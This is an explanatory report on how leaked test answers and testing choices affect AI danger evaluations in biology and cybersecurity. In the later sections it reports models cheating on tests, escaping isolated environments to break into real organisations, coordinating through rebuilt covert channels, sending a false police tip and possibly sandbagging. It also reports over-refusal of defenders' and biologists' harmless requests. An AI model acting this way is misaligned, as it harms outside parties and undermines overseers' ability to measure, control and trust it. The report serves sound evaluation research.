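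A live test also does not stop a system from copying human forecasts. Prediction markets publish their odds, and a bot that repeats them will look about as good as the people who bet there. Copying is fair if users only want the best available estimate, but it is no evidence that the bot can forecast by itself. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, has some evidence that its system does more than copy. The company bets only where its system disagrees with the market, so copying the market could not have produced its returns. Its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June, though that is a short record.

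Developers still rely on backtests to improve their systems because they can rerun the same questions with different instructions and compare the results. Hindustan Times describes this as wiping the bot's memory and giving it snapshots of past data. Wiping the memory removes the bot's notes but not what the underlying model learned in training, so the method is safe only for events after the model's training cutoff.

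Good live results on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions that governments most want answered, such as how a new policy would change the crime rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. The institute is working on a new test.

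## Biology tests and the laboratory trial

Researchers can check a suspicious forecasting test by waiting for real events, but they cannot safely check a biology test by waiting to see whether someone builds a weapon. AI developers therefore choose their safeguards partly from written tests, on which the best language models now score well above human experts. In a randomised trial in 2025, however, novices with language models completed a difficult laboratory procedure no more often than novices with only the internet, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Leaked questions could in principle explain the gap between the test scores and the trial result, but the evidence points to other causes.

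### What the written tests ask

The tests cover laboratory knowledge that has peaceful uses but could also help someone make a weapon. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), is entirely public. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A list of questions about actual weapons would itself be dangerous, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.

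According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long series of steps that a weapon requires.

Because the questions are public, a high score may also come from contamination. A low score can mislead too, since WMDP also serves as a target for "unlearning", or training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. A developer could train a model to fail these particular questions without removing the related knowledge. Li and colleagues report that they tried to recover the lost knowledge from their own unlearned model, using adversarial prompts and other methods, and could not.

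SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It is closer to daily laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The questions are meant to test knowledge that is important for competent work and hard to find through a web search. Virology experts wrote and reviewed them, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

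Human experts average 22.1% on the VCT. Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 58%, according to its system card (the document on abilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model). SecureBio found that an unreleased OpenAI model outscored every expert who had taken another biology test. On a newer test about pathogens that could be used as weapons, the model Beam scored 61% and experts scored 31%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

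Major developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic runs the test itself, so outsiders have to trust the company to keep the questions out of its training data. Two tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts how well biological sequences will work, give better protection. Dyno has never published the sequences and marks the answers itself, so Anthropic has high confidence that contamination does not affect the results. On one of these tests, Mythos 5.1 made better predictions than 90% of the 57 skilled people who had taken it.

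Small differences in VCT scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Scores can also be too low, because a model may refuse to answer questions that sound dangerous. To avoid this, Anthropic runs some of its biology tests on a version of the model without the usual safety training.

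### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The written tests leave out the person who would use the model. Researchers include that person by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory.

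The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

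Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to complete five tasks. They had to measure out small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. Participants could try as often as they liked, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

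The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all three of the middle tasks, the core sequence.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

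The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The best evidence that the models helped comes from the cell task. The difference in the second row narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and the one in the third row meets it. People with language models also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. So the models seem to have helped people get further, even though hardly anyone in either group got to the end.

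### What a trial of this size can rule out

The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not make the core sequence easy for novices. If the models had given each participant a 20% chance of completing it, four or fewer people in a group of 77 would have succeeded in less than one in a thousand such trials.

The trial can't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success, or that they cut it to about a quarter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

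If the models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the researchers calculate that a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If the models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still miss the effect about one time in four.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model, there is an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive, and an effect much above 2.6 is unlikely.

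This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished. It also probably reflects the easier tasks more than the harder ones. Across both groups, 95 people kept their cells alive, but only nine completed the core sequence. An average over the five tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the hardest ones, which matter most for assessing weapons risk.

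Even a clear success would not have shown that a novice could carry out such a project alone. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another.

The models are also old by now. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the newest models could do.

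### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

The models in the trial were chosen partly because they had done well on written tests, including the VCT. The gap between those scores and the laboratory result may be smaller than it appears, since the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But the models clearly did not turn novices into competent virologists.

Contamination is the explanation with the least evidence. Hong and colleagues do not propose it, and no study has compared the VCT scores of the trial's models with their scores on fresh questions of the same kind, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic. Mythos 5.1's results on Dyno's unpublished sequences show that a language model can do well in biology without leaked answers, but it is a later model and the task was different, so the results do not prove that the older models' scores were free of contamination.

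One result resembles what we would expect if models recall better than they reason. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a routine procedure. Participants had much more trouble with the DNA task, which required the models to analyse particular sequences and recommend particular fragments. The models often got these wrong, but that may be because the DNA task is harder.

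Another explanation is that written questions don't test manual skill or visual judgment. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn such work better by watching it than by reading about it. But missing hand skills can't be the whole explanation, because participants did best on the cell task, which depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The researchers had expected those demands to make it hard for beginners, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task on which language models helped most clearly.

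The third explanation is that novices use the models badly. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The trial offers some support for this, as 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at the cell task. Previous experience with language models made no clear difference either. Hong and colleagues conclude that effective use may take more skill than a four-hour course can teach. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

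Anthropic's work with Mythos 5.1 also supports this explanation. Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model found that its plans were optimistic and that it readily revised them when challenged. Users who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer of its errors and carried the rest forward. A test score can't show this problem because an examiner marks the model's answer and nobody has to act on it.

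### Trials with models from 2026

Anthropic has run more recent trials, though they tested plans rather than laboratory work. The wiki jc-aiwiki gives results from one that counted critical failures in virology protocols. People using Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.5 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the models helped much more with protocols than they helped Hong's participants with practical work a year earlier. Someone following a protocol with fewer mistakes may still fail at any of its steps.

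In a smaller, defensive exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

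Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests that the model can make up for a missing speciality when a trained biologist uses it with expert help. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed to the result. Five teams are also too few to measure a difference between specialists and other biologists.

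### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

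Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Much of the detailed evidence is therefore in the Mythos 5.1 card.

For CB-1, Anthropic relies on a precaution more than on proof. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the threshold, so it assumes that its strongest models have. Three sets of automated tests bear on the question:

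- **The VCT.** Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the expert average, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice that.
- **Two long virology tasks.** The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic's mark for a notable result is 0.80.
- **A test about the safety checks that DNA manufacturers run.** The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below Anthropic's mark for even low concern. Anthropic plans to drop this test, because the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

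Leaked questions are unlikely to change this decision. In the experiments on contaminated models of ordinary size, leaks raised scores by up to about 20 points. Subtracting 20 points from Mythos 5.1's 58% on the VCT leaves 38%, still well above the experts' 22.1%. Results on the long tasks are closer to the threshold, so a small inflation could matter. But Anthropic would probably still assume CB-1, since it already did so for weaker models.

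For CB-2, Anthropic gives more weight to experts who worked with the model than to its high test scores. Mythos 5.1 did as well as top human candidates on one of Dyno's tests and beat a specialised program on the other. Anthropic calls these abilities necessary but not sufficient for designing a new weapon. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a few leading experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

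The experts found that the model seldom produced new ideas, did not question badly framed problems, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and made plans that ignored the limits it had been given. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a leading specialist. The experts used a version without safety training, and Anthropic says these faults may have been somewhat worse in that version, which makes it slightly less confident in its conclusion.

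Anthropic thus needs only suspicion to apply the lower threshold, but wants strong evidence before it applies the higher one. It has been cautious about the lower threshold since 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to the model's *System card*. Hong's trial, which included Opus 4, found no significant benefit on its main measure, but it could have missed a doubling of the novices' chances, so the result does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

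Safeguards can block harmless requests from honest users. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, after too many harmless ones had set off its filters (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology, and applied the same kind of safeguards to Opus 5.5. For one of its biology models, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI limits access to qualified scientists and trusted organisations instead of restricting topics (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

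### Criticism of the companies' reports

The most direct criticism came in June 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish strong results on biology tests, then call their models safe enough without explaining how the results support that conclusion. It adds that the companies fail to bring out their models' full abilities, so the models may be able to score even higher. Contamination has the opposite effect, and both errors can affect the same score.

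Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, which states what score on each automated test would be notable and names the weaknesses that keep the model below CB-2. But the model passed the notable score on both of Dyno's tests and still fell below CB-2, so the decision depends on the judgement of a small group of experts. One of the three chemists found the model useless and the other two compared it to a knowledgeable colleague, so a different panel might well have assessed it differently.

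In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the CB-2 threshold used to cover any significant help with new weapons and now covers only a model that can replace leading specialists. That is a harder standard to meet, and he thinks Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification in a system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list it as an updated threshold. The objection has some merit, because a model that saves experts meaningful time might have met the old threshold but clearly falls short of the new one.

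Outside testers could make such judgements easier to trust if they test what is being judged. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two testers, METR and Frontier Design, the second of which ran the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1. But METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 speeds up AI research. It did not set out to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work does not check the biology decision.

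Readers also need to know who tested a model and how much access they had to it. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out this access, as well as the testers' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a published reporting standard called STREAM, and urged developers to disclose more in areas where they still disclose little.

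## What a test score can show about how dangerous a system is

A model might reach Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types, by repeating memorised procedures. Memorisation could not get it to the higher threshold, which covers new types, because nobody has written procedures for those yet. Evidence that a model has seen the answers to a biology test is therefore a good reason to doubt that it has reached the higher threshold, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has reached the lower one.

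A leak can also make a high score a poor sign of danger while leaving a low score almost as reassuring as before. The best evidence of danger that leaks cannot explain comes from cybersecurity, where models have broken into simulated networks with no prepared way in, and sometimes into real networks.

### Harm from a known answer and harm in unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a widely used program has a flaw, and someone publishes code that exploits it. The program's makers issue a fix, but some organisations take months to install it. Until they do, a model that has memorised the published code can attack them.

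Memorised attack code stops working once an organisation installs the fix for the flaw it exploits, and it may fail on a network with an unusual layout. The attacker then has to find another flaw or adapt the method, and only a model that can generalise will help. A score inflated by leaked answers would therefore exaggerate the danger to well-maintained networks, but not to those that never installed the fix.

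A correct answer is dangerous only if it brings somebody closer to doing harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares doing harm to climbing a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, materials and access. People start with different rungs in place. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it changes little for an ordinary person and more for a state that already has a nuclear industry.

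CSIS recommends that evaluators name the harm and the actor, then measure how much the model helps that actor. An answer that anyone could find in a library may become more dangerous if a model delivers it faster or to more people. CSIS mentions a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is only one step, however, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit in completing the practical work.

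### Why a leak weakens an alarm more than a reassurance

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 have some dangerous ability, so the chance that any one of them has it is 20%. An examiner gives them all a test. Of the systems with the ability, 90% score high. Of the other 800, only 5% score high if they have never seen the test, but 45% do if the answers were in their training data. These numbers are invented, but they show how a leak changes the meaning of each result:

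| | Clean test | Leaked test |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers with the ability | 180 | 180 |
| High scorers without it | 40 | 360 |
| **Chance that a high scorer has the ability** | **82%** | **33%** |
| Low scorers with the ability | 20 | 20 |
| Low scorers without it | 760 | 440 |
| **Chance that a low scorer has the ability** | **2.6%** | **4.3%** |

The leak adds 320 incapable systems to the high scorers, so most high scorers are now incapable. A high score is still some evidence of capability, because 33% of high scorers are capable, compared with 20% of all systems. The same 20 capable systems still score low, and they make up a larger share of the low scorers only because fewer incapable systems now score low.

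This calculation assumes that seeing a test never lowers a system's score, which is usually safe to assume. If the leak also helped the capable systems, so that 95% of them scored high, a system with a low score would have only a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, lower than on a clean test.

The assumption fails when developers use a public test such as WMDP as a target for unlearning. Suppose the related knowledge survives, but only 30% of the capable systems still score high, while the systems without the capability score as they would on a clean test. Of the 900 systems with low scores, 140 would then be capable. A system with a low score would still have a 16% chance of being dangerous, which is hardly better than not testing.

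Weak testing can also make scores less informative, even when no answers have leaked. An examiner who prompts a model badly, or gives it too little computing power, might get high scores from only half of the capable systems. A low score would then leave a 12% chance that the system is dangerous, nearly three times the chance on the leaked test. A developer may also train the model further after the test, which makes an old low score out of date. Some models may also underperform when they detect that they are being tested. For anyone relying on a low score, these problems are usually a bigger concern than leaked answers.

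### From short exercises to a 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well leading models can attack computer systems. Its short exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target and use it to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

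Developers can prepare a system for short public tests quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. He calls those benchmarks "useless".

A real attack takes many steps across several computers. To imitate this more closely, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

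Memorised answers are less useful in a long attack, because a model that has memorised one step can still get stuck on the next. Long tests also make it easier to see differences between models that are hard to see in short tests. Without retries, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts, while one that succeeds at each step 96% of the time would finish in about 27%. Real models can retry, so the actual difference would be smaller.

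*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failure on Cooling Tower was therefore a poor guide to what a newer version could do within weeks. AISI had warned against reading much into that failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

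AISI also found that its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task concealed some of GPT-5.5's ability. Under the cap, the model always solved five of the six longest tasks in the short-exercise suite, and without the cap it always solved the sixth as well.

These simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

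### Tests that contain no answer to leak

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest took a little over five hours, and a typical one took about 15 hours and cost $168.

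A leaked solution can't explain this result, because AISI had not planned a solution and the models succeeded the first time AISI used the test. The models presumably relied on a lot of general knowledge about computer security from their training, but they would also have that knowledge in a real attack.

The result has other weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and there was no security team to respond to the attack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or better software around the models might improve their results. That is a fair description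 of the models' ability in this kind of test, but they could succeed less often against a real company, which may have people watching its network.

OpenAI also checked whether leaked data had inflated one of its own alarming test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company was concerned about contamination, so it collected 20 serious flaws, disclosed only between June and August 2026, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

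The fresh test mattered because OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, called Critical, is defined by the ability to carry out new attacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies against such targets. A model that had only memorised old attacks could still be dangerous, but it would not be Critical. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and in September it concluded that Astra was.

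An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on current software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Irregular's difficulty ratings are rough, since Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges (17%) than on the "easy" ones (14%).

Irregular says Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but OpenAI says Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system in tests by OpenAI's own experts. Both reports may be accurate, because the two companies used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The reports leave some doubt about how well protected a system has to be to resist Astra.

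Irregular's short tests showed much less of the change between models. Sol already succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks, so Astra could improve only to 100%. Esposito and Zhang express this problem in a formula for how well a test item distinguishes the best models:

*discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)*

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is the item's exposure, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability and falls as the gap between them grows. Suppose φ is 1 for a well-matched item and 0.1 for one that is far too easy. If the well-matched item has an exposure of 0.4, its power is 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6, while the easy item has a power of only 0.1 even if it has never leaked. An examiner who replaces leaked items with clean but easy ones can therefore make the test worse.

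### When models under test entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. According to CSIS, they were trying to get the solutions.

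Any solutions the models obtained this way would be leaked answers and would invalidate their test score. But breaking into a real company's systems is strong evidence that a model can attack computers. An examiner who threw out the cheating runs would have discarded the test's most alarming evidence.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

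One break-in shows that a model can enter at least some real systems under some conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that the developers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards and that experts blamed avoidable weaknesses in the test environments. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a partner had left test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If a model attacks a real company under those instructions, that shows it is able to do so, but not that it would do so knowingly.

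We can't tell from Anthropic's review how often a model with an outside connection breaks into other systems. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the company found the three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. But only a model with an outside connection could have broken into anything, and we don't know how many runs had one. If only 300 did, the rate among those would be one in a hundred.

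The number of known incidents also depends on who looks and when. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts about 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He thinks the true number is probably over 80. He also says Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia. A sudden rise in reported incidents may therefore come partly from companies searching old records.

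Researchers can measure how often a model attempts harm by giving it the same opportunity many times. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. A model can evidently be more capable of harm than another and less inclined to do it. OpenAI notes that these figures describe behaviour under test conditions and without cyber safeguards, so they don't show how often the models would attempt attacks in ordinary use.

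### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

How testers score cheating can determine how capable a model appears. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

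Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
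| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was already several months old. The last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work and would suggest an enormous advance.

None of the rules measures quite what we want to know. Counting every attempt in which Sol cheated as a failure may underrate it, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes probably overrates it, because most real work has no hidden answer to find. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR. It also makes Sol look better than it is if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck.

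METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible use of the available evidence, but some of that evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

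### Dismissing a real danger or restricting a harmless system

How sure someone should be before restricting a system depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system without restrictions does k times as much damage as restricting a harmless one. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when:

*p × k > 1 − p*

In our invented example, the system has an 82% chance of being dangerous if the test was clean and a 33% chance if it leaked. If wrongly releasing a system is as bad as wrongly restricting it (k = 1), the developer should restrict the system in the first case but not in the second. If a wrong release is ten times as bad, the developer should restrict it in both cases, so it hardly matters whether the leak inflated the score.

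For the worst dangers, a leak matters more when the score is low. Suppose releasing a dangerous system is 30 times as bad as restricting a safe one. If an untested system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the developer should restrict it, since 20% × 30 is far more than 80%. Only a low score can justify release. A low score on a clean test reduces the chance of danger to 2.6%. That justifies release, because 2.6% × 30 = 78%, which is less than 97.4%. If the test has leaked, a low score reduces the chance only to 4.3%. That small difference is enough to rule out release, because 4.3% × 30 = 129%, which is more than 95.7%.

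The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show what can happen when people treat a warning as a technical fault. According to a timeline that CSIS describes, OpenAI discovered that models in training had been coordinating to cheat, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their means of communication, which they later used in the break-in. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that hospitals, utilities and banks could face greater risk if policymakers and defenders don't take the incident seriously.

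Others worry that high scores overstate what models can do. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), people who had used the cyber models in real environments found in May 2026 that the models may still need considerable human expertise.

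Needless restrictions also do harm, because people who defend networks use the same abilities as attackers. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, CSIS reports. Many defenders have found that leading models often refuse their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of Sol. Arrangements like this reduce the harm from a mistaken restriction, so a developer can reasonably restrict a model on weaker evidence.

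Karbasi's suspicion is reasonable for public benchmarks on which every model scores near the top. But it is not a good reason to dismiss the evidence about Astra, because Astra also did well on Zero Energy, on newly disclosed flaws and on Irregular's real systems. The remaining doubt is how Astra would do against people actively defending a network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, Help Net Security reports.

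Haigh also expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If he is right, restricting Astra gives defenders only a limited time to prepare. He advises them to fix flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if nobody can maintain them. These steps would also protect them from a model that had only memorised published attacks.
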